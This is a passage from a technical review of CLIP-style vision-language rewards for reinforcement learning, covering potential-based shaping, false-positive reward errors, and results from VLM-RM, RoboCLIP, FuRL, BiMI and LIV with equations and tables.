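The scale of the potential also matters, because the reward for the last step of a successful attempt is the task reward minus the potential the agent has built up. If that potential is larger than the task reward, the step into the goal looks bad to the agent at first. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) therefore keep a learned potential below 0.9 when the reward for success is 1. They use a small generative model's judgments of which of two images is closer to the goal. They argue that potential-based shaping can tolerate the model's mistakes because wrong judgments slow learning but don't change which policy is best.

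An ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy. For the drawer, this is about 0.37 at 100 steps from success, 0.90 at 10 steps and nearly 1 just before the end. The best action would then always receive a reward of exactly zero and every worse action a negative reward, so the agent could tell them apart after one step. A CLIP score that stays between 0.24 and 0.243 for the first half of the task contains almost none of this information, and turning it into a potential cannot add any.

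### Why false positives might do more harm

Noise can make the score too high in some states and too low in others. Huang and colleagues call it a false positive when an attempt that doesn't fulfil the instruction gets a reward, and a false negative when one that does gets almost none. They argue that false positives do more damage.

Their argument relies on Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. In that method, the agent starts with a guess $h(s)$ of the value $V^*(s)$, the highest return it could expect from state $s$. It then trains on an easier problem, with a changed reward and a lower discount:

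$$\tilde r = r + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,h(s'), \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

Here $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. A lower $\lambda$ makes the agent look less far ahead, and the guess stands in for the future it ignores. Cheng and colleagues split the trained policy's shortfall into two parts. Regret comes from solving the easier problem imperfectly, and bias from solving it instead of the original one. Writing $\pi$ for the trained policy, $\pi^*$ for the best one and $\tilde V^*$ for the best values in the easier problem, they prove that

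$$\text{Bias} \le (1-\lambda)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sum_{t\ge1}(\lambda\gamma)^{t-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big[h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big]\right).$$

The first sum grows when the guess is too low along the best policy's path, and the second grows when the guess is too high in the states the trained policy visits. A guess is pessimistic here if, in every state, some action satisfies $r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] \ge h(s)$. With a pessimistic guess, the second sum cannot be positive, so only the first matters.

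Huang and colleagues apply this to rewards in four steps:

1. The similarity score acts as the guess $h$.
2. Every route to the goal has to carry out the instruction. A high score for an attempt that hasn't done so makes the goal look closer than it is, so $h(s) > V^*(s)$.
3. One such overestimate breaks the pessimism condition, even if the guesses for all the following states are low. No action from $s$ can then promise more than $V^*(s)$, which is already less than $h(s)$.
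4. A false negative only lowers the guess, so the bound keeps its simple form. After a false positive the second sum is no longer under control, because it depends on where the agent goes, and the agent may go to the overrated states.

They conclude that false positives increase the bias "without an upper bound". Taken literally, this cannot be right. In their setting the only task reward is a single 1 for success, so no policy can fall short of the best by more than 1. Regret is never negative, which means that the bias cannot exceed 1 either. Cheng and colleagues also give a bound that covers overestimates. If adding some constant brings the guess within $\varepsilon$ of the true value everywhere, then

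$$\text{Bias} \le \left(\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^2\varepsilon.$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound multiplies the error by 35, so it may be too loose to be useful.

The contrast between the two errors also depends on where the scale starts. Cheng and colleagues prove that adding a constant to $h$ changes neither the regret nor the bias. For example, if a score stays between 0.24 and 0.27, subtracting 3.24 makes it satisfy the pessimism condition in every state, however many false peaks it has. This leaves the bias unchanged but makes the first sum larger. Overrating one state is thus equivalent to underrating all the others, and what matters is how the score orders and spaces the states.

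The two sums still differ in their weights. At the same $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, the weights add up to about 17 in the first sum and 100 in the second. A fixed overestimate in a state where the agent stays can therefore count about six times as much in the bound as an equal underestimate all along the best path. This fits the intuition that agents seek out overrated states and avoid underrated ones. But a looser bound doesn't prove slower learning, and underestimates can be harmful too. In one small example, Cheng and colleagues guessed zero everywhere and halved the discount, and the resulting policy was short-sighted. Using the value of acting at random as the guess worked much better, and this value was lower than the true one but followed the same trend.

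### Applying the argument to a CLIP score

A per-frame CLIP score fits some of the assumptions well. The method needs a guess that depends only on the current state, and the score of one frame from a fixed camera comes close to that. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the theory for rewards that depend on a whole stretch of behavior. By definition, every successful attempt also satisfies a single description of the end state, such as "an open drawer".

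The assumption that failures score near zero doesn't hold. Huang and colleagues define a false positive as any positive reward for an unfinished attempt. By that definition, a CLIP score of 0.24 makes every frame of every failed attempt a false positive, and false negatives never occur. They also move on to the next instruction once the accumulated score reaches a cap, which is 2.0 in the earlier methods they test. An unmodified score of 0.24 would reach this cap after nine steps of hovering. Their definition needs a threshold, or a baseline to subtract, before it is informative about raw cosines.

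Compared with a state's true value, a raw CLIP score is too high when the robot is far from the goal or can no longer succeed, and too low when it is near the goal. For example, a drawer ten steps from fully open has a value of about 0.90, so a score of 0.25 is far too low, even though the instruction is still unfulfilled.

The second step of the argument assumes that one definition implies the other, which isn't true for partial progress. Credit for a half-open drawer is a false positive under the first definition, but it is also what a dense reward should provide. Removing all such credit would leave a sparse reward, with the exploration problem that shaping was meant to solve. The argument applies more clearly to false peaks, such as a high score when the arm blocks the camera's view of a closed drawer.

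The theorem's last assumption is that the method lowers the discount, but the training procedure that Huang and colleagues print adds the score to the reward and keeps the original discount when it updates the agent's estimates. Plain CLIP-style shaping does the same. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the score's weight is about 0.05. In the hovering example, finishing is worth 1.01 one step before success, while hovering forever is worth 0.20 with the lower discount and 1.19 with the original one. With the same score and weight, the robot would therefore open the drawer under the lower discount that the theorem assumes, but would learn to hover under the original one.

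## What agents learn from these rewards

Some agents have learned from CLIP-style rewards alone, mostly to reach and hold a posture or to make a short movement toward one object. On robot-arm tasks with several stages, adding a CLIP-style reward to a sparse reward has often made no difference or made performance worse. One robot meant to open a door learned to move its gripper to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle.

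### Eight poses for a humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues report the clearest successes. They trained a simulated humanoid using the plain cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings as the reward, and it learned five of eight poses. They used ViT-bigG-14, the largest CLIP model publicly available at the time, and the first sentence they tried for each pose.

| Pose | Successful episodes (%) |
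|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100 |
| Lotus position | 100 |
| Standing up | 100 |
| Arms raised | 100 |
| Side splits | 100 |
| Hands on hips | 64 |
| Arms crossed | 0 |
| Standing on one leg | 0 |

An author of the paper judged 100 episodes for each pose, estimating whether the robot was in the pose for about 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 of the 100 steps. An episode counted as a success if the robot was in the pose for at least half the steps. The criteria were fairly strict. Kneeling required both knees on the floor, and hands that touched without crossing did not count as crossed arms. The researchers acknowledge that this procedure is basic and might be biased, and they published videos of the agents.

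Each percentage describes a single policy. The researchers trained with four random seeds and kept the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward, so 100% means that this policy was reliable, not that every training run worked. But they didn't need to know the true pose to choose it. In 10 million steps of training, an agent could have found a wrong posture that scored higher than kneeling, and the policy with the highest reward would then have failed. That didn't happen for five poses, which is good evidence that the score can be highest for the correct pose even under heavy optimization.

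The agent needs little information about progress to learn these poses. Three of the five successful poses are on the floor, and a humanoid that moves at random soon falls over, so it probably gets into many postures near the floor by accident. Once it is in the pose, it earns the high score at every step it stays there.

Rewards based on single images can fail to teach movements. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, point out that running requires the legs to alternate, while a single-image score is highest for whichever frame looks most like "running". An agent can maximize such a score by repeating that pose. They tested their own method, which scores videos from several cameras, against VLM-RM and RoboCLIP on nine humanoid tasks and ten Meta-World tasks, and report that it did consistently better. Their method also changes how the score combines with the task reward, so the comparison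 doesn't show how much the videos helped.

### Why three poses failed

Rocamonde and colleagues think that standing on one leg may be very hard or even impossible in this simulator because the humanoid's feet are round. For the other two poses, they blame CLIP's difficulty distinguishing small differences. Further work on the sentences and training settings didn't help much, and neither did goal-baseline regularization. Strong regularization made the results worse.

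The humanoid's failure to cross its arms probably wasn't caused by a shortage of captions, since crossed arms are surely no rarer in captioned photographs than the splits. More likely, the encoder misses small differences, or the robot's arms don't look enough like human arms. The learning algorithm may also have failed. Nobody trained the humanoid on a correct reward for crossed arms, so it isn't clear that the algorithm could have found the pose even with one. Putting the robot into the pose by hand and scoring the picture would show whether CLIP recognizes it.

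### Textures and model size

The researchers gave the humanoid and its background more realistic colors, and replaced the camera that follows the robot with a fixed one angled slightly downward. They tested the effect of these changes on kneeling:

| Colors | Camera | Successful episodes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36 |
| Realistic | Original | 91 |
| Realistic | Fixed | 100 |

The encoder and the sentence stayed the same, so the jump from 36% to 91% is strong evidence that the simulator's appearance matters. The new colors may also have made the robot easier to see against the background, so the gain may not come from realism alone.

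In the simpler environments, agents trained on CLIP's score solved CartPole and the textured version of MountainCar every time at most regularization strengths. They never learned to solve the plain version of MountainCar, where the score had a poor slope.

Model size also mattered. With two seeds per model, the humanoid learned to kneel only when ViT-bigG-14 provided the reward. The success rate was 0% with OpenAI's smaller original model and with the middle-sized ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14. The two middle-sized models were trained on the same captions as ViT-bigG-14, so the captions alone don't explain their failures.

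The distance that the researchers calculated between CLIP's scores and yes-or-no labels is known as EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). In general, it first removes any difference that potential-based shaping could have made, but for a reward that depends only on the state reached, this just subtracts the average. The correlation between score and label is then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_{\text{label}}}{\sigma_{\text{score}}}\left(\bar s_{\text{goal}} - \bar s_{\text{other}}\right),$$

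where $\bar s_{\text{goal}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{other}}$ are the average scores of frames with and without the finished pose, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation.

This measure penalizes gradual rises and also ignores the order of unfinished states. Randomly shuffling the scores among the frames where the robot isn't kneeling would leave the averages, the spread and the EPIC distance unchanged.

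EPIC distance improved smoothly with model size, while success in training jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest models. One possible reason is that the distance is an average, so a few wrong postures with very high scores barely affect it, but an agent that finds one can stay there. The test frames also came from an agent trained with the largest model, so they may not include the postures that a smaller model scores too highly.

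### RoboCLIP's short tasks

Sontakke and colleagues tested their text-based end-of-episode reward on three Meta-World tasks, which were closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. They first trained agents on the similarity score alone, then continued with the true task reward. They compared these agents with GAIL and AIRL, which learn a reward from demonstrations. Each method had one demonstration, recorded as exact states rather than video.

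Before any training on the true reward, the RoboCLIP agents could complete the tasks and earned more than twice the task reward of the other two methods. But all three tasks require little more than moving the arm to an object and pushing. Closing a drawer is so easy that agents with only a sparse reward learned it in every run in experiments by Fu and colleagues.

After a fixed number of training steps, Sontakke and colleagues chose the best RoboCLIP policy by its true task reward. Their results show that training on the RoboCLIP score produced a good policy at some point, but not that anyone could have used the score to identify it. Rocamonde's group chose policies by the CLIP reward itself, which is a harder test of the reward.

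To check whether the score works on robot videos, the RoboCLIP researchers collected ten videos per task with different amounts of true reward, and correlated that reward with the score for each task's description. The correlation was highest for the correct description, but this could be true even if all the correlations were weak. In the larger comparison by the ReWiND researchers, RoboCLIP's score did not tend to rank successful attempts above failed ones.

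On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup or opening a faucet, policies trained with text or human videos sometimes approached the object but didn't finish the task. After additional training on one demonstration that included the robot's actions, these policies completed the tasks.

The video results suggest that S3D can represent more about movement than its text scores use. In a simulated kitchen, agents learned to move a kettle, slide open one cabinet and swing open another from a score that compared their videos with a single demonstration. They also copied the demonstration's style, and one agent reproduced a wide circular swipe. Another copied a twist of the wrist but missed the handle and opened the cabinet by pushing near the hinge.

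Videos from outside the simulator also worked, including animations of a hand pressing a button and opening a drawer, and a phone recording of somebody opening a fridge. To describe closing a drawer, the researchers took the vector for a video of a robot pressing a button, subtracted the vector for "red button" and added the one for "green drawer". An agent trained with this combined vector did better than one trained with text alone, probably because the video supplied the pushing motion.

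A single demonstration video gave better results than several. The researchers attribute this to averaging the video vectors, because the average may not correspond to any successful attempt.

### A gripper in the right place beside a closed door

Fu and colleagues examined what happens when the score misses details of a task. They first plotted the score over the course of an expert's button press, together with the gripper's distance from the goal. The score reflected some of the progress but didn't follow it closely.

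A larger comparison used 50 attempts by each of three policies: an expert, a partly trained policy that never succeeded, and one that acted at random. The scores of the expert and the partly trained policy overlapped heavily. At some moments, the partly trained policy scored at least as high as the expert did at the point of success. So the score did not reliably identify the finished task or the stages before it.

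They then watched trained agents. Besides the one that settled beside a window, they describe an agent that had to open a door. Its gripper moved toward where it should have been after opening the door, but the door stayed shut and the arm remained stuck in a corner for the rest of training.

The paper describes the reward for these agents in two ways, as the score alone and as the score plus a sparse task reward. The difference hardly matters for an agent that never succeeds, because its task reward is the same at every step and only the score can vary with its actions.

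The door result looks like a direct consequence of a score that peaks at the end state, but it is weak evidence about the effects of web captions. The encoder was LIV, which was trained further on kitchen videos, with descriptions paired only with the last frames. In those frames, the hand is usually where the finished action left it, so LIV may have learned from this later training to match descriptions with hand positions.

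### Ten Meta-World tasks

Fu and colleagues' main experiment covered ten tasks, with five agents per task and one million steps for each. The goal stayed in the same place throughout training. They gave the score a weight of 0.05 when they combined it with the sparse reward. The table shows the average success rate and the results for three of the tasks.

| Reward | All ten tasks (%) | Open door (%) | Open drawer (%) | Press button (%) |
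|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse only | 37 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| VLM-RM score only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse + LIV score | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse + CLIP score | 38 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse + LIV score, with relay | 54 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| FuRL with LIV | 76 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| FuRL with CLIP | 70 | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The 0% for VLM-RM was probably measured with LIV, not CLIP. The paper names LIV as the encoder for these experiments and doesn't name a different one for the VLM-RM rows. When it later switches to CLIP, it says that the previous experiments used LIV. The humanoid experiments had also needed the largest CLIP model and ran for ten times as many steps. The failure is still striking, because the tasks included closing a drawer. Goal-baseline regularization didn't help on any task.

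Adding CLIP's score to the sparse reward made almost no difference to the average success rate, which was 38% with it and 37% without. Adding LIV's score lowered the average to 28%, but that is a difference of only four or five runs out of 50. (One of the sparse-only results must be slightly off, since five runs that each count as 0 or 1 cannot average 50%.) The difference was clearer for opening a door, where none of the five agents with LIV's score succeeded, compared with three of the five with CLIP's.

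LIV's score did harm here before the agent's first success. Fu and colleagues subtracted 1 from the task reward at every step, so an agent lost 1 for each step before success. Because this penalty is the same everywhere, even a small score can decide where the agent goes until it first succeeds. The algorithm also rewards varied actions, which helps the agent explore, but this wasn't always enough to get away from a false peak. An incentive to hover near the goal can't explain the harm. A cosine can't exceed 1, so with a weight of 0.05 it could add at most 0.05 per step, far too little to make waiting worthwhile.

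In tests of different weights on two tasks, large values usually led to poor results, while small ones could make learning slower or less consistent. Replacing the instruction with "None" usually hurt performance. Agents could learn faster with a more detailed instruction, such as "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer", than with "Open a drawer".

Fu and colleagues did not test their main explanation, domain shift, by changing the pictures. They say a larger encoder could make the reward less fuzzy but probably wouldn't eliminate the problem.

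Later reruns show that results for these rewards depend on the setup. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) repeated an earlier comparison on Meta-World with the same task descriptions and largely the same code. Agents trained on CLIP and RoboCLIP scores did better than the earlier study reported, while that study's own method did worse on the soccer task.

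Zhou and colleagues reran several of the methods in the table on eight Meta-World tasks, again with five seeds. Their reward did better overall than LIV's score, the relay method and FuRL, and roughly matched a hand-written dense reward that uses the exact state. The other methods' remaining failures therefore probably didn't happen because the tasks were too hard for the learning algorithm.

### How FuRL improved the results

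FuRL changes both the score and the way the agent explores. It leaves the encoder as it is and puts a small trainable network after each half, one for image vectors and one for text vectors. Training uses pairs of images in which one, $o^+$, should score higher than the other, $o^-$. With $r$ for the new score, the loss is

$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; r(o^-) - r(o^+) + \delta\big),$$

which is zero once the better image is ahead by the margin $\delta$, here 0.1.

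Before the agent first succeeds, an image ranks higher if its vector is closer to that of a goal picture. After the first success, the score is instead trained to track progress using two other comparisons. Images from successful attempts should score higher than images from failed ones, and within a successful attempt, later images should score higher than earlier ones.

In the change to exploration, called relay, two agents take turns within an episode. One is trained with the score and the other with only the sparse reward, and both add to the same store of experience. If the score has led the first agent to a false peak, the second can move the robot away. The relay stops once the store contains 2,500 images from successful attempts.

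Relay accounts for more than half of FuRL's advantage over plain LIV. It raised the average from 28% to 54% without correcting the score. Adding learning from successful attempts raised it to 70%, and adding the goal picture raised it to 76%. Without relay, the agent never learned to press the button or open the door, because it found no successes from which to correct the score.

After the correction, the score along the expert's button press was generally higher near the goal. This counts against the idea that the encoder is too weak to register progress. The small networks received only the frozen encoder's vectors, computed from pictures that were still artificial, so the vectors must have contained information about the stages of the task that the original similarity score didn't use. But the networks learned one task at a time, and they may have relied on the position of the arm rather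 than the state of the button.

FuRL never learned to insert a peg or to pick up a puck and place it, both of which require gripping an object and then moving it. In the paper's example of pushing a puck to a goal, the expert gripped the puck first, but the robot shoved it along without gripping it. When the goal changed position from one attempt to the next, FuRL averaged 64.6%, compared with 57.4% for relay and 49.8% for the sparse reward alone. Its lead over the sparse reward was 15 points, down from 39 with a fixed goal.

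### Longer games and fine-tuned encoders

Huang and colleagues tested similarity rewards in three games that take many steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to find keys and exits while avoiding falls and enemies. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game, and in the Minigrid task the player has to visit objects in a set order. A list of instructions divided each game into smaller tasks.

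The Pixl2R reward compared the latest frame with the current instruction, while the ELLM- reward used several frames. The researchers started with encoders from CLIP or X-CLIP, a version of CLIP for video, and fine-tuned them on recordings from the games. The fine-tuning data had about 80,000 pairs of instructions and observations for each of Crafter and Minigrid, and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. Because of this fine-tuning, the results concern similarity rewards in general more than the effects of web captions.

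To see what the fine-tuned encoders had learned, Huang and colleagues altered pairs that matched:

- They played the recording backward.
- They negated the instruction, for instance by adding "do not".
- They joined two recordings and their instructions, then swapped the order in only one of them.
- They joined two pairs but left out half of the recording or half of the instructions.

The altered pairs scored high when they should have scored low. Partial credit is reasonable for half of a recording, so a high score there would be a fault only if it were close to the score for the whole recording.

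During training, agents received rewards across large areas of the games, far from where they had completed an instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, they were rewarded even for falling off cliffs. This may be because the researchers had fine-tuned the encoders on recordings of successful play, which would have included few or no falls for the encoders to learn to score low. In Minigrid, the rewards also often failed to register completed instructions. The researchers attribute this to the game's abstract shapes, although the encoders had learned from 80,000 examples of them.

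They also tested the fine-tuned encoders on separate data, using a threshold to decide whether an instruction and an observation matched. For the single-frame version in Crafter, they report a precision of 0.98, meaning that 98% of the pairs accepted as matches were correct, and conclude that high precision on such data doesn't guarantee a good agent. But the recall and F1 score in the same table row imply a precision of about 0.62. If 0.62 is correct, more than a third of the accepted pairs were wrong even before an agent began to exploit the errors.

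### Scores against a curiosity bonus

Huang and colleagues compared these rewards with DEIR, a curiosity method that rewards the agent for new kinds of observations. All agents used the same basic algorithm, PPO. The numbers below combine the success rates on each game's smaller tasks, and higher numbers are better.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
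| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R + curiosity | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- + curiosity | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Averaged over the games, Pixl2R scored 49% below curiosity and ELLM- scored 41% below. Agents with no added reward scored 28% below curiosity, so the similarity rewards caused only part of the gap. Compared with no added reward, the similarity rewards made little difference in Montezuma's Revenge and clearly lowered scores in the other two games. The strongest evidence of harm is in Minigrid, where adding Pixl2R to curiosity reduced the score from 55.5 to 17.3.

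In Crafter, the instructions were part of the problem. The researchers gave agents a fixed sequence of steps for mining a diamond and found that this hindered them, because survival depends on reacting to events such as a zombie attack. Even a reward that scored those steps perfectly might have lowered the agents' performance.

### Simulated errors

Huang and colleagues studied errors without an encoder by writing rewards for Montezuma's Revenge that used the player's exact position. The player had to cross three rooms to reach an exit. The correct version rewarded reaching each target in order. A second version also gave small rewards anywhere within a certain distance of a target, and a third rewarded reaching the targets in any order. Most agents also received a curiosity bonus, this time from a method called RND. Learning speed is the share of training episodes that succeeded.

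| Reward | Learning speed | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| Correct instructions | 0.287 | 100 |
| Curiosity | 0.550 | 100 |
| Curiosity + correct instructions | 0.608 | 100 |
| Curiosity + payments near targets | 0.183 | 73.3 |
| Curiosity + targets in any order | 0.051 | 16.7 |

The false rewards did serious damage, and neither captions nor pictures could have caused it. When the rewards ignored the order of the instructions, the player kept trying to follow the last one, walking left to the door, without first getting the key. An encoder that ignores order could mislead an agent in the same way.

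The researchers treat curiosity alone as the case where every instruction reward is missing, and conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The table supports this conclusion only for agents that can explore well without instructions. Without a curiosity bonus, agents succeeded 0% of the time when every instruction reward was missing and 100% of the time with correct instructions. Agents also learned more slowly with correct instructions than with curiosity, because the instructions described a longer route. They sent the player over a ladder and a conveyor belt, while curious agents found they could jump straight to a rope.

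A further test compared missing rewards with false ones. One version removed a percentage of the correct rewards, and the other added one-time rewards of 0.1, a tenth of the normal size, to the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false rewards lowered the final score more. But the same percentage can produce different amounts of error. In a game with 100 targets and 10,000 other states, 10% would mean removing 10 rewards of 1 or adding 1,000 rewards of 0.1, so the false rewards would total ten times as much as the missing ones.

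### Paying once for a confident match

Huang and colleagues propose a reward called BiMI that pays only when the similarity score passes a high threshold, and only once per instruction. They set the threshold so that about 90% of known matches would pass. The payment is also smaller for instructions that have recently triggered the reward often:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[s \ge \hat q\,] - p(l),\, 0\big)$$

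Here $s$ is the similarity score, $\hat q$ is the threshold, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last term, $p(l)$, is instruction $l$'s share of recent matches.

Giving the reward only once raised Pixl2R's score from 12.4 to 31.2 in Minigrid and from 9.4 to 10.7 in Crafter, but did not help in Montezuma's Revenge. Also subtracting $p(l)$ raised the score further in Minigrid and improved it in Montezuma's Revenge. In Crafter, it lowered the score to 7.95, below the original reward's 9.4, because the player has to repeat actions such as drinking water and the subtraction reduces the reward for them.

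The best results came from combining BiMI with curiosity, but they look less impressive next to curiosity alone:

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI + curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI + curiosity | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

The new reward produced a clear gain only in Montezuma's Revenge. In Minigrid, it mostly stopped doing harm, and in Crafter the agents still did much worse than with curiosity alone. Agents now earned very little reward for falling off cliffs, though Zhou and colleagues say the method hasn't solved the problem of false positives.

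BiMI gives no reward for similarity scores below its threshold, so it doesn't measure progress within an instruction. Its gain in Montezuma's Revenge supports using similarity scores to recognize completed steps and curiosity to guide the agent between them.

False positives also persist when a yes-or-no judgment from a generative model replaces the similarity score. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) prompted such a model to judge whether a robot had completed its task. In a nut-assembly task, the model often answered yes too early, and an agent trained only on these answers collected high rewards without ever completing the task.

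## Experiments that change the score

If changing one part of a CLIP-style reward makes it follow progress, that part probably contributed to its earlier failure to do so. This inference is strongest when nothing else changes, but few published fixes change only one part. A change can also compensate for a fault in another part. For example, a goal image can supply information that the task sentence lacks.

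### Goal-baseline regularization

The optional refinement in VLM-RM leaves the encoder alone. Besides the task sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", the user writes a baseline sentence, "a humanoid robot". Let $g$ and $b$ be the vectors of the task and baseline sentences and $s$ the vector of the current image, all scaled to length one. Draw a line $L$ through $g$ and $b$, and let $\text{proj}_L\, s$ be the point on it closest to $s$. Rocamonde and colleagues define the reward as

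$$R_\alpha(s) = 1 - \tfrac12\big|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\, s + (1-\alpha)\,s - g\big|^2,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the regularization. At strength 0 this is the plain cosine, because the vectors have length one:

$$1-\tfrac12|s-g|^2 = 1-\tfrac12\,(1+1-2\,s\cdot g) = s\cdot g$$

To see what a higher strength does, split $s$ into its closest point on the line and a remainder $q$ at right angles to the line. Let $t$ be the position of that point, with 0 at the baseline and 1 at the goal. The reward becomes

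$$R_\alpha(s) = 1-\tfrac12\Big[(1-t)^2|g-b|^2 + (1-\alpha)^2|q|^2\Big], \qquad t = \tfrac12+\frac{s\cdot g-s\cdot b}{|g-b|^2}.$$

Regularization shrinks the term with $q$, which contains everything about the image that is unrelated to the difference between the goal and baseline sentences. At full strength, only $t$ is left, which depends on how much better the image matches the goal than the baseline. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as the offset of a hub image, cancels out.

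For example, take vectors of three numbers and let $g = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $b = (-0.6, 0.8, 0)$. These two sentence vectors differ only in the first number, so at full strength only the first number of the image vector affects the reward.

| Frame | Image vector | Strength 0 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: robot upright | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.640 | 0.775 | 0.820 |
| B: halfway down, with a shadow | (0.1, 0.7, 0.707) | 0.620 | 0.811 | 0.875 |
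| C: the same scene, but the encoder misses the change in posture | (0, 0.7, 0.714) | 0.560 | 0.755 | 0.820 |

The robot makes progress from A to B. The shadow lowers the plain cosine, but both regularized rewards rise. In C, full regularization removes the effect of the shadow but gives the same reward as in A, because the first number doesn't reflect the robot's movement. A projection can't recover information missing from the image vector. It can also discard useful information, for instance if the encoder represented bent knees only in the third number. If the shadow had changed the first number, the projection would have kept that error.

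For kneeling, Rocamonde and colleagues measured the effect of regularization only as EPIC distance from yes-or-no labels. Regularization reduced this distance for every model size, and most for the smaller models. The agent trained without regularization already knelt in 100% of episodes, so regularization could not raise its success rate. Because EPIC distance ignores the order of unfinished states, the result doesn't show whether the score rose more steadily as the humanoid knelt down. For the three poses that the humanoid had not fully learned, a strength of 0.2 made little difference, while strengths of 0.4 and 0.6 were harmful. Irrelevant variation in the image therefore seems to explain some of the error in recognizing a finished pose, especially with smaller encoders.

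### Contrasting sentences

Other rewards use the same difference between two sentences. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a CLIP reward from an earlier method, ZeST, that contrasts the task with its opposite, such as "close microwave" with "open microwave". Let $u_i$ and $u_0$ be the vectors of the current and first images, and $v$ and $v_0$ those of the task and its opposite. Then

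$$r_i = (u_i-u_0)\cdot(v-v_0) = (u_i\cdot v-u_i\cdot v_0)-(u_0\cdot v-u_0\cdot v_0).$$

The second bracket is constant within an episode, so subtracting the first image only makes the curve start at zero. The curve's shape comes from the contrast between the sentences. (The first-frame term in *Reward-Zero* does change the shape, because it compares images with each other.) Agents pretrained with this reward picked up a cup in simulation reasonably well, though less consistently than agents pretrained with R3M, an encoder trained on first-person videos. The comparison was between encoders, so it doesn't show how much the opposite sentence helped.

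Baumli and colleagues contrast the goal with other goals that can be achieved in the same environment. They draw these at random and keep them fixed throughout training. With a single alternative $b$, their probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s\cdot g-s\cdot b)/\tau}},$$

which again depends only on the difference. At a temperature of 0.01, the goal needs a lead of just 0.03 to reach a probability of 0.95. They did not train agents without the alternatives for comparison, so the benefit of the contrast is unknown.

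Increasing the encoder's size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the reward more accurate on recorded episodes from Playhouse, a simulated home where an agent finds, lifts and moves objects. Agents trained with the larger models also achieved more of their real goals. This supports the explanation that weak encoders make the reward worse at recognizing finished tasks. It can't show whether larger encoders track progress better, because agents received a reward only when the score passed a threshold.

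The choice of contrast caption probably matters. "An open window" would cancel much of what an image adds to every score, but it would reveal little about how far a drawer has moved. "A closed drawer" might be more informative, because people presumably stop using that caption once they see a gap. If they start writing "an open drawer" only near the end, the difference between the two scores would rise early and late but stay flat in between. This is a prediction from the ideal formula, not a measured result.

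Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, also used CLIP to compute a reward from a text goal and raw pixels. Rocamonde and colleagues credit them with the first success of this kind in robotic manipulation, but note that they had to fine-tune the image encoder on a carefully made robotics dataset, so their success doesn't show that wording alone can fix the score.

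### LIV's training loss

LIV adds a loss about time to CLIP's loss. Let $o_1$ be the first frame of a video, $g$ now its last frame, $o$ and $o'$ two consecutive frames in between, and $l$ the description. With $S$ for the cosine divided by $1-\gamma$, Ma and colleagues minimize

$$L = -(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[S(o_1,g)\big]+\log\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{S(o,g)+1-\gamma S(o',g)}\Big]+L_{\text{CLIP}}(g,l).$$

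The exponent is zero when $S(o,g)=\gamma S(o',g)-1$, so each frame's score should equal the discounted score of the next frame minus 1 for the extra step. The middle term penalizes frames that score too high compared with the next one, and the first term keeps early frames from being too far from the goal. The last term matches the final frame with its description.

Ma and colleagues also used a version of the time loss in their original training on kitchen videos that replaced the goal image with the description. That training therefore connected earlier frames with text, although the text described only the outcome. They left this version out when they fine-tuned models for particular environments, so the fine-tuning experiments are a cleaner test.

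These experiments trained the original CLIP further, using either LIV's loss or CLIP's own loss on the same data. The Meta-World data came from 50,000 short episodes of random actions, labeled with whatever tasks the robot completed. The simulated kitchen data came from 50 demonstrations of each of five tasks. A planning program then proposed sequences of actions and used the learned score to choose among them.

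| Starting encoder | Fine-tuning loss | Kitchen success (%) | Meta-World success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 0 | 18.2 |
| CLIP | CLIP's | 3.2 | 30.7 |
| CLIP | LIV's | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| LIV | None | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| LIV | LIV's | 20.0 | 55.2 |

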